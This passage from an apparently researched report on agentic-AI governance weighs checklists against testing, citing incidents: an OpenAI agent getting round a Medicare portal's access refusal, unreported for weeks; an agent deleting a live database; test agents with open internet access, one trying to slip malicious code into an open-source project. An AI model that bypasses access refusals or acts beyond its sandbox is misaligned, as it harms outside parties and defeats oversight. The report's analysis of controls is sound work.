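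But it isn't clear who would have asked Replit Joshi's question. People who try a tool like this to build an app don't usually send the company a questionnaire first, and many wouldn't know that their test data and live data should be separate. Replit's own staff were in the best position to ask. A customer could still have learned the answer by creating a live database with nothing important in it and telling the agent to delete it.

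The Medicare incident involved an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research medical spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that a statistics portal refused it some information, and it found a way round the restrictions. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister described the impact as relatively minor. The more worrying part is how long it took for anyone to act. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives this timeline, based on government documents:

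| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |

IMDA had recommended stopping an agent and alerting a person when the agent attempts unauthorised access. If OpenAI had asked itself how quickly that would happen, an accurate answer could have been "nearly eight weeks", which would have been hard to accept. The recommendation is easier to follow on a company's own systems than when an agent browses thousands of outside websites. On those websites, a site's refusal may look like any other error message, and the developer needs some way to notice that the agent has gone from requesting access to trying to break in.

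Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's customer, so it had no contract in which to demand prompt notice. But it could have asked whether it would detect an agent in its own systems. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its systems had missed the breach. Nearly all of the question sets in this report are for people who build, buy or use an agent, and the owner of a website that an agent visits may do none of these. NIST, NSA and CISA didn't publish their advice to coordinate with affected parties until October.

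Anthropic's incidents, mentioned in the section on security, happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April 2026. IMDA recommends running agents in self-contained environments for high-risk work, and weighing the realism of tests against the danger of giving agents tools that affect the real world. It doesn't list either point among its May changes, so both were probably in the January version.

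An ordinary question would have been least useful in this incident. Someone who had read the plan but not checked the configuration might have sincerely answered "yes" to "Is the test isolated?" IMDA's May advice on the OpenClaw agent came closer to a useful check, because it recommended attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions work. A tester who tried to open an outside website from inside the environment could have found the fault in minutes. But it's easy to name the right website to try after somebody has reported the fault, and a complicated environment may have several faults.

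Some tests by the UK's AI Security Institute illustrate a different problem with yes-or-no questions about access. ICAEW reports that the institute had not restricted its agents' access to the open internet, and that some of them attempted harmful actions against real people and organisations. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer caught it. A yes-or-no answer about access can't settle whether the benefit of realistic conditions justified the risk to outsiders.

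A relevant question or recommendation existed for each of the three faults before it became public, although part of the best question for Anthropic came after its first incidents. No public record shows anyone asking these questions and getting an answer. The incidents are evidence that the questions cover real dangers, but weaker evidence that using them would have prevented anything.

### The dispute over box-ticking

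Some practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues expected a checklist to make matters worse. One recalled that people had completed security checklists and then wrongly assumed they were safe. Others feared that teams would do the minimum needed to tick each item, particularly if managers were rewarded for appearing to have done the right thing.

Software makes this easier. LatticeFlow AI's *IMDA / Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a web page from a company that sells AI evaluation tools, turns the Singapore framework into 18 risks and 94 controls. The total seems to count repeated controls more than once, and human approval at important steps appears under at least six of the risks. The page's section for pass-or-fail tests contains no tests yet, so a company could mark all 94 controls as complete without learning much about its agent. If the supplier also uses software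 to write its answers, as Cyber Sierra's customers can, perhaps nobody will have examined the agent.

Defenders of shared questions reply that the questions create records, assign duties and reveal gaps. The Australian inquiry supports the claim about records. Under questioning, OpenAI admitted that its response "was not good enough" and that it should have told the affected parties much sooner. It has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents took actions that nobody intended. A senator's request also produced almost 100 pages of government emails and messages, which revealed publicly that OpenAI's warning had sat unread in an inbox.

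A parliament asked these questions after a widely reported breach, so the answers don't show that a voluntary checklist would have produced the same facts. For most agents in the Index, Staufer and colleagues got no substantive comments from the company. Shared questions seem to create a useful record mainly when someone can insist on an answer, such as a parliament, a regulator or a customer who hasn't paid yet.

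Questions about duties and gaps depend less on outside pressure. For example, "Who reads the security inbox at weekends?" takes a minute to answer, and if nobody does, a manager can change the rota. It makes little difference if the person asking only wanted to finish a form.

The two sides also disagree partly because they have different kinds of question in mind. Madaio and colleagues deliberately left numerical targets out of their fairness checklist and asked teams to "scrutinize" possible harms, hoping teams would discuss them instead of just trying to meet a threshold. That makes sense for fairness, because people disagree about what it requires. Whether an agent can delete a live database is a factual question, better answered by checking the agent's permissions than by discussion. But whether an agent should reject job applicants is much more like the fairness case, and a list of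 passed tests could hide the fact that nobody discussed it.

An organisation can find out fairly easily which side is right about its own process. It can count how many of its last ten completed assessments led someone to remove a permission, delay a launch or reject an agent. If none did, the agents may all have been fine, so the next step is to pick two or three of them and test whether a few of the answers are true. If those answers are wrong, the critics are right about that organisation, and it should spend the time on testing instead of another form.
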